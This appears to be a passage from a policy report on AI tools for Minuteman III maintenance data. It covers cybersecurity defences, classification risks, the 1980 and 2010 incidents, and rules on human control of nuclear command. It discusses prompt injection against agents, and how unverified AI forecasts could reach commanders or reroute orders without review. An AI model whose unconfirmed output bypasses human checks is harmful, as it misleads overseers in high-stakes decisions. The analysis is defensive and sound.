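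The six agencies in the Australian-led group recommend using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad access to sensitive data. This guidance is not binding, but the Air Force's plan seems to conflict with it, because the agent that Breaking Defense described would start with controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive by definition. A tool with a few fixed, read-only queries would raise fewer of these concerns than an agent that chooses its own steps, so the Air Force could ask bidders to explain why their design needs an agent.

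### Compromise and loss of a supplier

Attackers can enter a customer's systems through a supplier's software, and a company that holds a copy of the records is also a target. The supply-chain platform from Air will serve both Minuteman III and Sentinel, so a breach might expose weaknesses in both missiles' supply chains. No breach of the platform appears to have been publicly reported.

The Pentagon has had trouble enforcing security in its contracts. GAO (2021) found that some weapons contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, and that officials later added only vague ones. Contractors are responsible only for what their contracts require. In March 2026, GAO reported that the Pentagon had not done enough to check whether its hundreds of thousands of contractors were following its cybersecurity rules, according to Setty's *GAO Says DOD Should Better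 Assess Contractors' Cyber Risk* (2026).

CISA recommends that contracts require the supplier to list the software components in its product, state where it stores data and whether it will train AI on that data, and report any sign that the AI gives improper advice. CISA also advises buyers to ask whether the product can run on their own premises without a constant internet connection, and whether they can switch off its AI features. A supplier may charge more for an on-premises version, which the buyer will have to maintain.

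The supplier may also withdraw, or the government may drop it. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. A maintenance office that depended on one of those models would have had six months to choose, connect and test a replacement.

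AI companies often retire models within a few years, while Minuteman III may serve until 2050. Even without any dispute, the Air Force could lose the commercial model behind a tool it bought to help with obsolescence. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform offers some protection because users can choose between models from different suppliers, Military Times reported. But switching is harder when a contractor has built software around one model, and the new model would need fresh tests.

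The Air Force would be safer if it owned the joined records, the test questions and the approved links between part numbers, and kept them in a format that other software can read. Engineers could then use an ordinary database search if the AI became unavailable. They would need to practise working without the AI occasionally, since CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes manual skills.

### What audits have found

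GAO's public audits of cybersecurity cover weapon systems in general and NNSA's nuclear complex, but not the Minuteman III maintenance records. In its 2018 audit of weapons under development, GAO reported that testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed. HSToday reported that this was partly because of weak password management and unencrypted communications, and that programme officials dismissed some results as unrealistic. By 2021 the Pentagon was doing more cyber testing.

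Some of that progress may be at risk. The Pentagon's operational test office has lost nearly 100 civilian posts since May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO (2026) found that the cuts limit how thoroughly the office can oversee weapons testing. Stopping work on one support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. A shortage of experienced testers makes independent checks harder to arrange, although the office does not necessarily review maintenance software.

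GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) gives the fullest account of cybersecurity in the warhead complex. GAO checked three kinds of computing for six basic practices, including clear responsibilities, a risk strategy and continuous monitoring.

| Computing environment | What GAO found in September 2022 | What NNSA has done since |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IT, including systems for weapons design | NNSA had four of six practices fully in place, and its contractors had three | Revised its security plan and directive in 2024, including rules on continuous monitoring |
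| Factory equipment and building controls | NNSA had none fully in place | Worked out the resources it needed in a February 2024 business case |
| IT inside weapons or in contact with them | Most practices were in place or under way, but there was no risk strategy | Issued a strategy in September 2023 |

GAO also found that three of NNSA's seven site contractors did not believe they had to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. NNSA made that duty explicit in December 2022 and strengthened it in September 2024. GAO now lists all nine of its recommendations as implemented.

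This is progress, but much of the evidence for it consists of plans and directives, such as a business case for protecting factory equipment, which do not show that the protections are in place. The SharePoint breach came after NNSA had issued these documents, but it exploited a newly discovered flaw, so it does not prove that the programme failed. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reported that NNSA might have hundreds of thousands of factory and control systems and was still at an early stage of listing them, though that work has probably advanced since. NNSA officials said that current warheads contain little vulnerable IT because they are so old, while new designs due after 2030 may contain more. The modern software that tracks an old warhead's parts can still be vulnerable to hackers.

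### The defences and what they cost

The main technical defences protect against different things, and each makes the tool less convenient.

| Defence | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The tool changes or deletes records | Theft and misleading answers | Staff must enter corrections another way |
| Least privilege | A user or program reaches records it does not need | Theft of records the user is allowed to see | Administrators must keep permissions current, and some urgent searches will fail |
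| One-way link | An intruder in the tool travels back to the source systems | False records and hidden instructions arrive with the data | Extra equipment, delays and missing data |
| Separate copies by classification | A break-in on a less secure network exposes secret records | Theft within each network | Duplicate systems whose records may disagree |
| Signed records | Someone changes a record unnoticed after approval | An authorised person signs a false record | Managing keys and dealing with decades of unsigned files |

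Read-only access probably offers the most benefit for the risk, since the Minuteman III tool is mainly meant to find and display information. Read-only access also limits the damage from prompt injection, as long as the agent cannot send what it reads to anyone else.

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. The Australian-led guidance warns against checking permissions only when the software starts, because they may change while it is running. At a missile wing, the system should check at every request that the technician still works there and still needs the record. It should also apply the technician's permissions, not the agent's broader ones. An office that struggles to keep permissions up to date will be tempted to give everyone full access.

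The system should also log every request somewhere the agent cannot alter. But the six agencies warn that agents produce large volumes of repetitive records, so people may miss evidence of a break-in even when it is in the log.

A one-way link is often a cable with a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. Because no request for a missing file can be sent back, the sender has to repeat data or add information that lets the receiver reconstruct what was lost. Such links would suit measurements from silos and daily copies of repair logs. CISA recommends a looser version for industrial sites, in which the equipment network sends data out and the AI system has no persistent access to that network.

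A digital signature shows who approved a record and whether anyone has changed it since. Software calculates a short code from the record's contents, and the signer uses a private key to sign that code. If someone later alters even one digit in a part number, the record no longer matches the signed code. NSA recommends signing the original data, having whoever revises it sign each revision, and storing the history in a ledger that accepts only additions. It also recommends signatures that should withstand quantum computers, which is sensible for records that may have to last until 2050.

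But an engineer who signs a scan of a 1968 drawing today can confirm only that the scan matches the paper, not that the drawing is correct. Signing the entire archive would take years, so the programme could start with the approved links between part numbers, because there are relatively few of them and a single false link can affect the answer for every silo.

### Moving from controlled to secret data

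The Air Force may later extend the Minuteman III tool from controlled unclassified information (CUI) to secret data, but the tool could produce secret information before then. Under Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, a collection of unclassified facts can be classified if together they reveal something sensitive that they don't reveal separately. A work order and a stock record might each be CUI while a list of every missile off alert is secret. The software might not flag an answer that is secret, and the user might not recognize it as secret.

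NSA advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. This is a useful minimum, but it would set the classification too low for an answer more sensitive than any of its sources. Before the first phase begins, the Air Force could have a cleared team try to derive secret facts using only the CUI version. The results would show which records to keep apart and which questions to block. Blocking too many questions would defeat the purpose of linking the data, because engineers need to know which part is failing across the force.

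The same rule causes another problem once the system holds secret records. An answer that draws on one secret file is secret even if it contains only a bolt's torque limit, so a maintainer would need a clearance and an approved terminal to read it. The most practical arrangement is probably two systems. The CUI system would send copies of its records through a one-way link to a secret system, and nothing would return automatically. Maintainers could keep using the CUI system for routine work while a smaller group searched all the records in the secret one.

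CISA warns that measurements used to train an AI system may remain in it statistically for a long time. A model trained on secret records would therefore also have to stay on the secret network, and its supplier could not simply take it back to improve it. Giving an unchanged model the records it needs for each question is safer, although the stored questions and answers would still be secret. ChatGPT's approval for CUI would not cover this work, because the Pentagon sets a higher standard for cloud services that hold secret data. An intruder in the maintenance records would have to cross further barriers, described in the next section, to reach command systems.

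### AI as a defence

Joined records can also help the Air Force detect attacks and dishonest suppliers. Counterfeit parts are a particular danger for an old missile because buyers may have to look for obsolete components outside the original maker's sales network. In 2012 GAO reported that its investigators had posed as a company and bought 16 military-grade electronic parts online. Twelve were suspected counterfeits, and the other four had part numbers that GAO had invented.

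Some of the 12 had date codes later than the last year the real manufacturer made the part. A linked database could flag these with a simple rule and no AI. Machine learning is more useful for comparing photographs or X-rays of a delivered chip with images of genuine ones to find odd markings or internal wiring. It needs genuine examples to learn from, which may be scarce for a component that went out of production in the 1970s. Inspectors would still need to test any suspicious part.

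Software can learn how people normally use a system and report unusual activity, such as an account that usually opens 40 drawings a day suddenly opening 4,000. If 2,000 people each use the system 250 days a year, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per user per day produces about 500 false alarms a year, or two each working day, which a small team could investigate. An intruder who copied only 40 drawings a day might escape notice, so the alarm would work better alongside strict permissions than in place of them.

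The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) argues that AI can strengthen cyber defence but cannot replace basic security measures. An AI agent that guards the records also needs access to them, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns in further guidance that such agents are vulnerable to prompt injection and may leak data themselves. A simpler program that only raises alarms, leaving security staff to decide whether to block an account, would avoid much of that risk.

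## Can maintenance AI be kept separate from command and launch authority?

Officials who describe AI for missile upkeep usually add that people, not software, will control the weapons. That makes the tool sound separate from command, but "separate" can have at least four meanings:

- No shared network: data cannot pass between the tool and the systems that command the missiles.
- No power to act: the tool cannot operate equipment, send orders or change the records that others rely on.
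- No shared organisation: the people who run the tool and the people who command the missiles work in different units.
- No influence on belief: nothing the tool produces changes what commanders think about their forces.

Suppose a records tool runs on an isolated computer at the Minuteman III programme office in Utah. It can only read copies of old files, and its users have no place in the chain of command. The tool flags defective power supplies in 100 missiles, and an engineer who finds the report convincing telephones Air Force Global Strike Command. The tool still cannot control the missiles, but a general now believes that a quarter of the land-based force may not work.

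Keeping such a tool away from the launch equipment is the easier part. An intruder who took over an office database would have to reach the equipment in the launch control centres, whose software needs nuclear certification. They would then need a launch message that two officers would accept as a genuine presidential order. In normal conditions, crews in more than one centre must also act before a missile launches. None of these barriers depends on the maintenance records being accurate.

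Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe an "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a President's order to launch, and a weapon must never launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. Barriers against intruders mostly serve the "never" requirement. A false maintenance report threatens the "always" requirement, because it may lead leaders to give up on working missiles or rely on faulty ones.

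Separation by organisation is also incomplete. The programme office is far from the launch crews, but according to GAO, each missile wing has both a maintenance group and an operations group, which staffs the launch control centres. Maintainers at a wing could easily pass a tool's output to the people who operate the missiles.

Commanders need to know which missiles work, so the Air Force could not remove all of maintenance AI's influence on what they believe, and should not try. It can decide what checks a finding must pass before commanders receive it as fact.

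### How maintenance information reaches commanders

Launch crews monitor their missiles over the same links they use to control them. Computers in the launch control centres regularly query each missile about its health, and the replies return through the cables that connect the silos to the centres. A fault report can therefore begin as a signal on a command link, before anyone writes a work order. The data tool that the Air Force asked about in July would probably receive only the later paperwork. But the Air Force wants a near-real-time picture, and if it ever fed live status signals into the tool, it would need something like the one-way link described earlier to keep the networks apart.

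Command equipment also needs repair. Davis, the head of Global Strike Command, told the Senate in April 2026 that upkeep of the command and communications equipment built into Minuteman III needs full funding. A year earlier, the Air Force had begun looking for software to manage such work. Its request for information, *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication (NC3) Classified Maintenance Information System (CMIS)* (2025), was first posted on 7 April, and companies had until 13 June to reply. The request was market research and did not promise a contract.

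The system would first support field maintenance of some of the command's NC3 equipment, according to OrangeSlices AI's *US Air Force RFI*, which reproduced the notice. The system would run in a cloud approved for secret data. The contractor would also develop application programming interfaces, which let other programs request data from the system or send data to it.

The published description of the NC3 maintenance system does not mention AI, but the Rapid Sustainment Office, which is behind the request, is also in charge of the Air Force's predictive maintenance. Once the failure history of radios and terminals is in one database, the office would have an obvious reason to add forecasts. A wrong forecast about this equipment could matter more than one about a missile part, because if it led a crew to take a working receiver out of service, a launch control centre could lose one of its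 ways to receive an order.

Maintenance data also reaches commanders through summary figures. Davis told the Senate that 98 percent of the Minuteman III force was "mission capable", which for 400 missiles means about 392. He also counted 410 active risks from ageing parts that could affect the system's availability. He said the flight-test programme evaluates the reliability models and "strategic planning factors" of the combatant command. Test and maintenance results thus help determine how many missiles planners expect to work.

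A small error in a reliability estimate can have a large effect. Suppose planners count on 392 available missiles and expect 85 percent of them, or about 333, to work once launched. If an AI analysis of test recordings wrongly lowered the estimate to 80 percent, they would expect about 314 to work. They might then assign more weapons to some targets or ask for a larger force, even though the missiles had not changed.

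Global Strike Command pools data to help its leaders assess risk. One product for this, the Common Risk Picture, also helps them choose a course of action, according to Green's *STRIKEWERX defense innovation informs Global Strike data analytics*, an account from the command's innovation hub. Maintenance data would be a natural input to it.

Sellers of maintenance AI also market it to commanders. When Virtualitics expanded its work on bombers and missiles in 2022, the announcement promised both commanders and maintainers data for predicting maintenance and staffing needs (AviationPros, *US Air Force Global Strike Command to Boost Aircraft Availability and Mission-Readiness*, 2022). Such a product is meant partly to influence what commanders believe.

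### The 50 missiles that dropped out of contact in 2010

On 23 October 2010, five launch control centres at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with all 50 missiles in their squadron, one-ninth of the Minuteman III force at the time. Staff received error messages and "launch facility down" warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010).

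The control centres are supposed to take turns sending health queries, but one had begun transmitting in the wrong time slot. The queries collided and jammed the link, though the missiles had not failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the collisions to 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency. The crews needed about 45 minutes to isolate the problem. They moved control of all 50 missiles to a single centre, which normally controls ten, then brought the others back one by one, keeping one offline for study.

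During that time, officers could not tell from their displays whether the cause was a failed link, faulty missiles or a break-in. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that security forces took cameras to all 50 launch sites and that the physical inspections took several hours. Although the fault was in equipment that checks the health of missiles, officials informed President Obama, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

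The Air Force said that nobody could have launched a missile without authority and that the squadron could still have carried out its wartime mission. An airborne control centre could have taken over. But John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, told a panel that losing contact with 50 missiles because of one circuit board was a serious reliability problem. In about 300 shifts, he had seen crews lose contact with a single missile three or four times, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force and Noonan could both be right, since the backups may have been sound even though the main link was fragile.

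Investigators traced the failure to a repair in which somebody had replaced a circuit card and left it an eighth of an inch short of fully seated in its slot, according to the Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* (2013). The same thing had happened in 1998. Investigators recommended after that incident that crews lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards to check that they were level, but the Air Force had not adopted all of the recommendations. The 2010 investigators thought that this simple check might have prevented the failure.

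An AI search tool could have helped a technician who looked up the card find the 1998 report and its advice. But the technician would have had to search first, while adding one line to the official repair instructions would have reached everyone who replaced a card. A ban on network connections would have achieved little here, because maintenance affected command through the technician's manual work.

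### The false attack warnings of 1980

The false warnings that Sagan studied also began with equipment used to check other equipment. In 1980 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) analysed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The line-checking messages described earlier, which looked like attack reports of zero missiles, went out over the same circuits.

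On 28 May the display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at almost the same time the alternate centre's display showed 9,000. The numbers vanished so quickly that nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The next failure, early on 3 June, lasted much longer. The table combines the accounts in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, and *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter.

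| Time after the first false display | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Two submarine-launched missiles at SAC, rising to 200 | SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no launches |
| Within 2 minutes | SAC's display soon cleared | SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines, then to shut them down but stay aboard |
| 6 to 12 minutes | 2,020 land-based missiles at SAC, then 200 missiles at the Pentagon | The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of the command posts |
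| Soon afterwards | 220 missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed | The duty officer raised the conference to a higher level, and Pacific Command launched its airborne command post |
| 32 minutes | False data no longer in doubt | The conference ended, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because, according to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

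NORAD's engineers then tried to reproduce the fault by running the live warning system as it had been on 3 June. On the afternoon of 6 June they reproduced it, which sent false missile warnings to SAC and the Pentagon again, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD had added software after the first alert to catch bad messages, but it did not stop these.

Investigators traced the false numbers to the chip mentioned earlier, which was in a device that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and looked normal, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending. The chip was probably to blame, but Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

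The repairs were sensible. NORAD gave the line-checking message its own format, with no field for missiles, and installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, in most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The first change has an equivalent in maintenance, where software that tests or simulates a fault should never send its results in the same format as a report of a real fault.

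People still disagree about how reassuring the episode was. Hart and Goldwater thought that the system as a whole had worked, because people judged the false data correctly and took no irrevocable step. The research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) reconstructed the events minute by minute and reached a gloomier conclusion. It found no good reason for the higher-level conference on 3 June, when everyone already believed the data were false, or for SAC's second engine start on 6 June. SAC kept its alert going that day for about 13 minutes after the command posts had ended their conference. The people involved were following checklists, which apparently didn't cover what to do when nobody trusted a display.

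Both readings fit the evidence. People prevented the worst outcome but not the alert, which an adversary can see. In November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack leaked from a computer test into NORAD's live displays. American fighters took off, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter about the "tremendous danger" of such mistakes.

An AI error would probably be harder to recognise than the one caused by the faulty chip in 1980. The chip produced absurd numbers that differed from one command post to the next, and officers could check the display against satellites and radars. A records tool that had confused two part numbers would give every office the same believable figure, with a list of silos and a work order for each. The only independent way to check for a hidden fault in a missile may be to send a crew to the silo to test it.

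### A false report about 100 missiles

In the invented power-supply example, suppose that two supplies from a bad batch have failed, either in a quiet week or during a crisis. The tool wrongly treats a similar part number as the same item and identifies 100 missiles as having supplies from that batch. None of them does, and all 100 were among the 392 that commanders counted as ready.

| Step | In peacetime | In a crisis | Human check that would stop the error |
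|---|---|---|---|
| The tool issues its report | An engineer has days to read it | The report appears on a shared display within minutes | An engineer compares the two part numbers in the original records |
| The wings hear of it | Maintainers test a few silos first | Wings may lack the time or permission to take missiles off alert | A technician tests the actual part |
| Global Strike Command updates its count | Staff list the fault as suspected | The count falls from 392 to 292 | An officer refuses to change the count without a confirmed test |
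| Senior leaders learn the figure | They hear of a possible problem and a plan to check it | They hear that a quarter of the land-based missiles may not work | An adviser asks who confirmed the fault, and how |

In peacetime the silo test is a powerful check. Suppose all 100 missiles had the fault, each test had a nine in ten chance of detecting it, and the tests' errors were unrelated. Three tests in a row would then all miss the fault only once in 1,000 tries. If each visit takes a missile off alert for two days, the force would lose six missile-days of alert time to the three tests, compared with 200 if crews went to all 100 silos at once.

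The same visits could take too long in a crisis. A commander might instead rely more on submarines and order bombers to disperse, which an adversary might take for preparation to attack. Crews arriving at many silos could also look suspicious. Or an adviser might suspect sabotage and urge the President to act before more missiles failed. A calm commander could decide to wait, since 292 missiles, the submarines and the bombers would remain. But in each case, people would be using the authority they are supposed to have.

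If genuine faults on this scale appear once in 20 years and the tool falsely reports one every two years, only about one report in 11 is correct. That estimate is less useful to a commander in a crisis, because an enemy would have more reason to sabotage the missiles, which would make a genuine fault more likely, and to plant a false report. The commander would need evidence about this particular fault. Comparing the part numbers in the original records takes only minutes, which makes it the most valuable check in the table, provided that the report identifies the records and an engineer is on duty to read them.

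The reverse mistake would attract less attention. If 100 missiles did have the fault and the tool reported them as sound, the count would stay at 392 and nobody would have a reason to send a crew. Routine tests might find the fault eventually, so the Air Force would be unwise to cut them just because a tool's forecasts looked good.

### What officers have said about AI in command systems

Senior officers have consistently said that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversees nuclear policy on the Air Force staff, told an Air & Space Forces Association conference that year that this person would always be the President. Senior officers have been much more open to AI in the steps before and after that decision.

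On the same panel, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force proposed using AI to help maintain the command systems themselves. It could find trends in historical data, predict maintenance needs, help plan upgrades and reduce unexpected interruptions. Rose acknowledged that putting AI into NC3 carried risks and called for thorough testing and oversight. Major General Ty Neuman of Global Strike Command went further and suggested that AI could choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from national leaders to the forces that would fire the weapons.

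The two proposals could become linked, because software that chooses a path for an order needs data on which radios and relays are working, and a predictive maintenance system would be one source. A false forecast that a relay was about to fail could then change the path of a presidential order without any officer reading the forecast. In that design, the maintenance tool would have some control over how orders are routed, even though its own code and permissions had not changed.

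Neuman wanted to keep a human in the loop because, he said, if the data were corrupt, there would be no way to know whether the output was right. Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a person cannot detect corrupt data from the output alone. The officers in 1980 caught the error because they had satellite and radar data that had not passed through the faulty device. A person checking a maintenance forecast likewise needs a second source, such as a measurement at the silo or the original drawing.

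General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, was just as firm that AI must not make nuclear decisions. But in a November 2024 talk that TWZ quoted, he said AI could speed up several jobs, including understanding "the status of my forces." A false maintenance report would travel through that same flow of information. In a speech a few weeks earlier, Cotton had called for research into how errors cascade from one AI model to another and how AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024).

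### What the rules on human control cover

American doctrine places maintenance inside nuclear command and control, which the Pentagon divides into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing forces. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that managing forces includes the maintenance and logistic support of nuclear weapons. A promise to keep people in control of every function of nuclear command would therefore cover maintenance, but most of the promises governments have made are narrower.

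| Statement | What people must control | Does it cover maintenance? |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French working paper, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons | Possibly, if a finding is critical to what a leader hears |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| American defence act for fiscal year 2025 | The carrying out of a President's decision | Only if a tool affects how the weapons or their safeguards work |
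| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communication systems that use AI | Possibly for tools within those systems, but not for a separate parts database |

The 2022 paper's wording is the broadest because it includes the word "informing". A tool that lowered the count of ready missiles from 392 to 292 during a crisis would surely help inform a decision. But the paper does not mention AI, and a government could argue that a maintenance estimate is useful without being "critical". The United States later put the same wording in a draft of its political declaration on military AI, then left it out of the final version, along with every other reference to nuclear weapons.

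Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a notable agreement between two rivals, and its clear wording is part of its value, but it is not binding. It also leaves each side free to use AI for everything before that decision, including determining which weapons are available.

The principle of positive human action in the American defence act, described earlier, appears in a policy statement that sets no procedure or penalty. In the same statement, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards through the functioning of weapon systems or the validation of messages from command authorities. That language might cover a tool that decided whether a safety device was fit for service, but it would not cover a search tool for drawings unless the tool's mistakes led crews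 to install the wrong part.

The UN resolution calls on nuclear-armed states to keep human control and oversight of command systems that use AI. In November 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The full Assembly adopted it the next month with similar support, though General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The United States had already made its own promise to keep human control, so its vote is poor evidence that it wants to automate launches. The vote suggests instead that the governments with the most warheads do not want the Assembly to set the terms.

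Binding law has changed little since then. Cortino and Murphy, writing in May 2026, found no legal framework that requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. For the American missile force, the Air Force's own certification rules still come closest to governing a maintenance tool. They cover what the software does to weapons and equipment, but little of what it leads commanders to believe.

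### Whether a line at the launch decision is enough

Supporters of drawing the line at the launch decision can argue that it is clear. A government can say whether software has the power to order or carry out a launch, and rivals can understand a promise that it does not. Nobody could draw an equally clear line around everything that informs a President, which would include weather forecasts, spreadsheets and telephone systems. Commanders have relied on computers for decades, and *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* questions whether it matters much if AI does some of the processing. A wider ban would also rule out useful tools for work that most analysts consider low risk.

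The 1980 and 2010 incidents give this view some support. In 1980 the false data came from a warning system, and people stopped the error well short of a launch, even though a warning system is much closer to a launch decision than a parts database is. In 2010 the crews lost contact with 50 missiles and restored it in under an hour. A mistaken maintenance forecast would normally have to pass an engineer, a wing and a command staff before it reached anyone with authority over nuclear weapons.

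Shanahan thinks a line drawn at launch authority comes too late in the process. He considers automated launch the gravest danger, but one that governments understand and can prohibit fairly easily. He is more worried that AI in other systems will give leaders false confidence in what they know. A decision to use nuclear weapons comes at the end of a long process involving many connected systems, and small errors in several of them can combine. Leaders may not know that AI shaped the information in front of them, and in some situations they would have only minutes to ask.

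Shanahan does not use maintenance as his example, and he expects AI to be valuable for some support work, including weapon safety. In September 2025 he wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Neuman's remarks earlier that year look like evidence of such an intention, at least for routing messages. If so, the indirect effects that worry Shanahan may occur alongside direct ones.

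The events of 1980 also support his side. SAC started its bombers' engines and Pacific Command sent up an aircraft, though no one came near a launch decision. A rule that only kept AI out of that decision would have permitted both actions. It would also permit every step in the invented crisis, from the lower missile count to the dispersal of bombers, because people would have ordered each one.

The launch line is therefore necessary but leaves a gap. The Air Force could close much of it, without regulating everything that informs a President, by adding a rule for when a maintenance finding changes the official status of a missile or a piece of command equipment. An AI forecast could prompt an inspection, but only a named person could change the count of ready missiles, after a test or a check of the original records. Until then, any display for commanders would show the forecast separately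 and label it as unconfirmed and AI-generated. Shanahan asks for similar disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options.

Confirming faults under such a rule would take maintainers' time, and a genuine fault would stay out of the official count for hours or days until somebody had checked it. In a fast crisis, a commander might reasonably want to hear immediately about an unconfirmed fault in 100 missiles. The rule would allow that, since it governs the count and the label rather than what one officer may tell another. An engineer could still telephone a general, who would be able to see that nobody had yet tested a power supply to confirm the fault.
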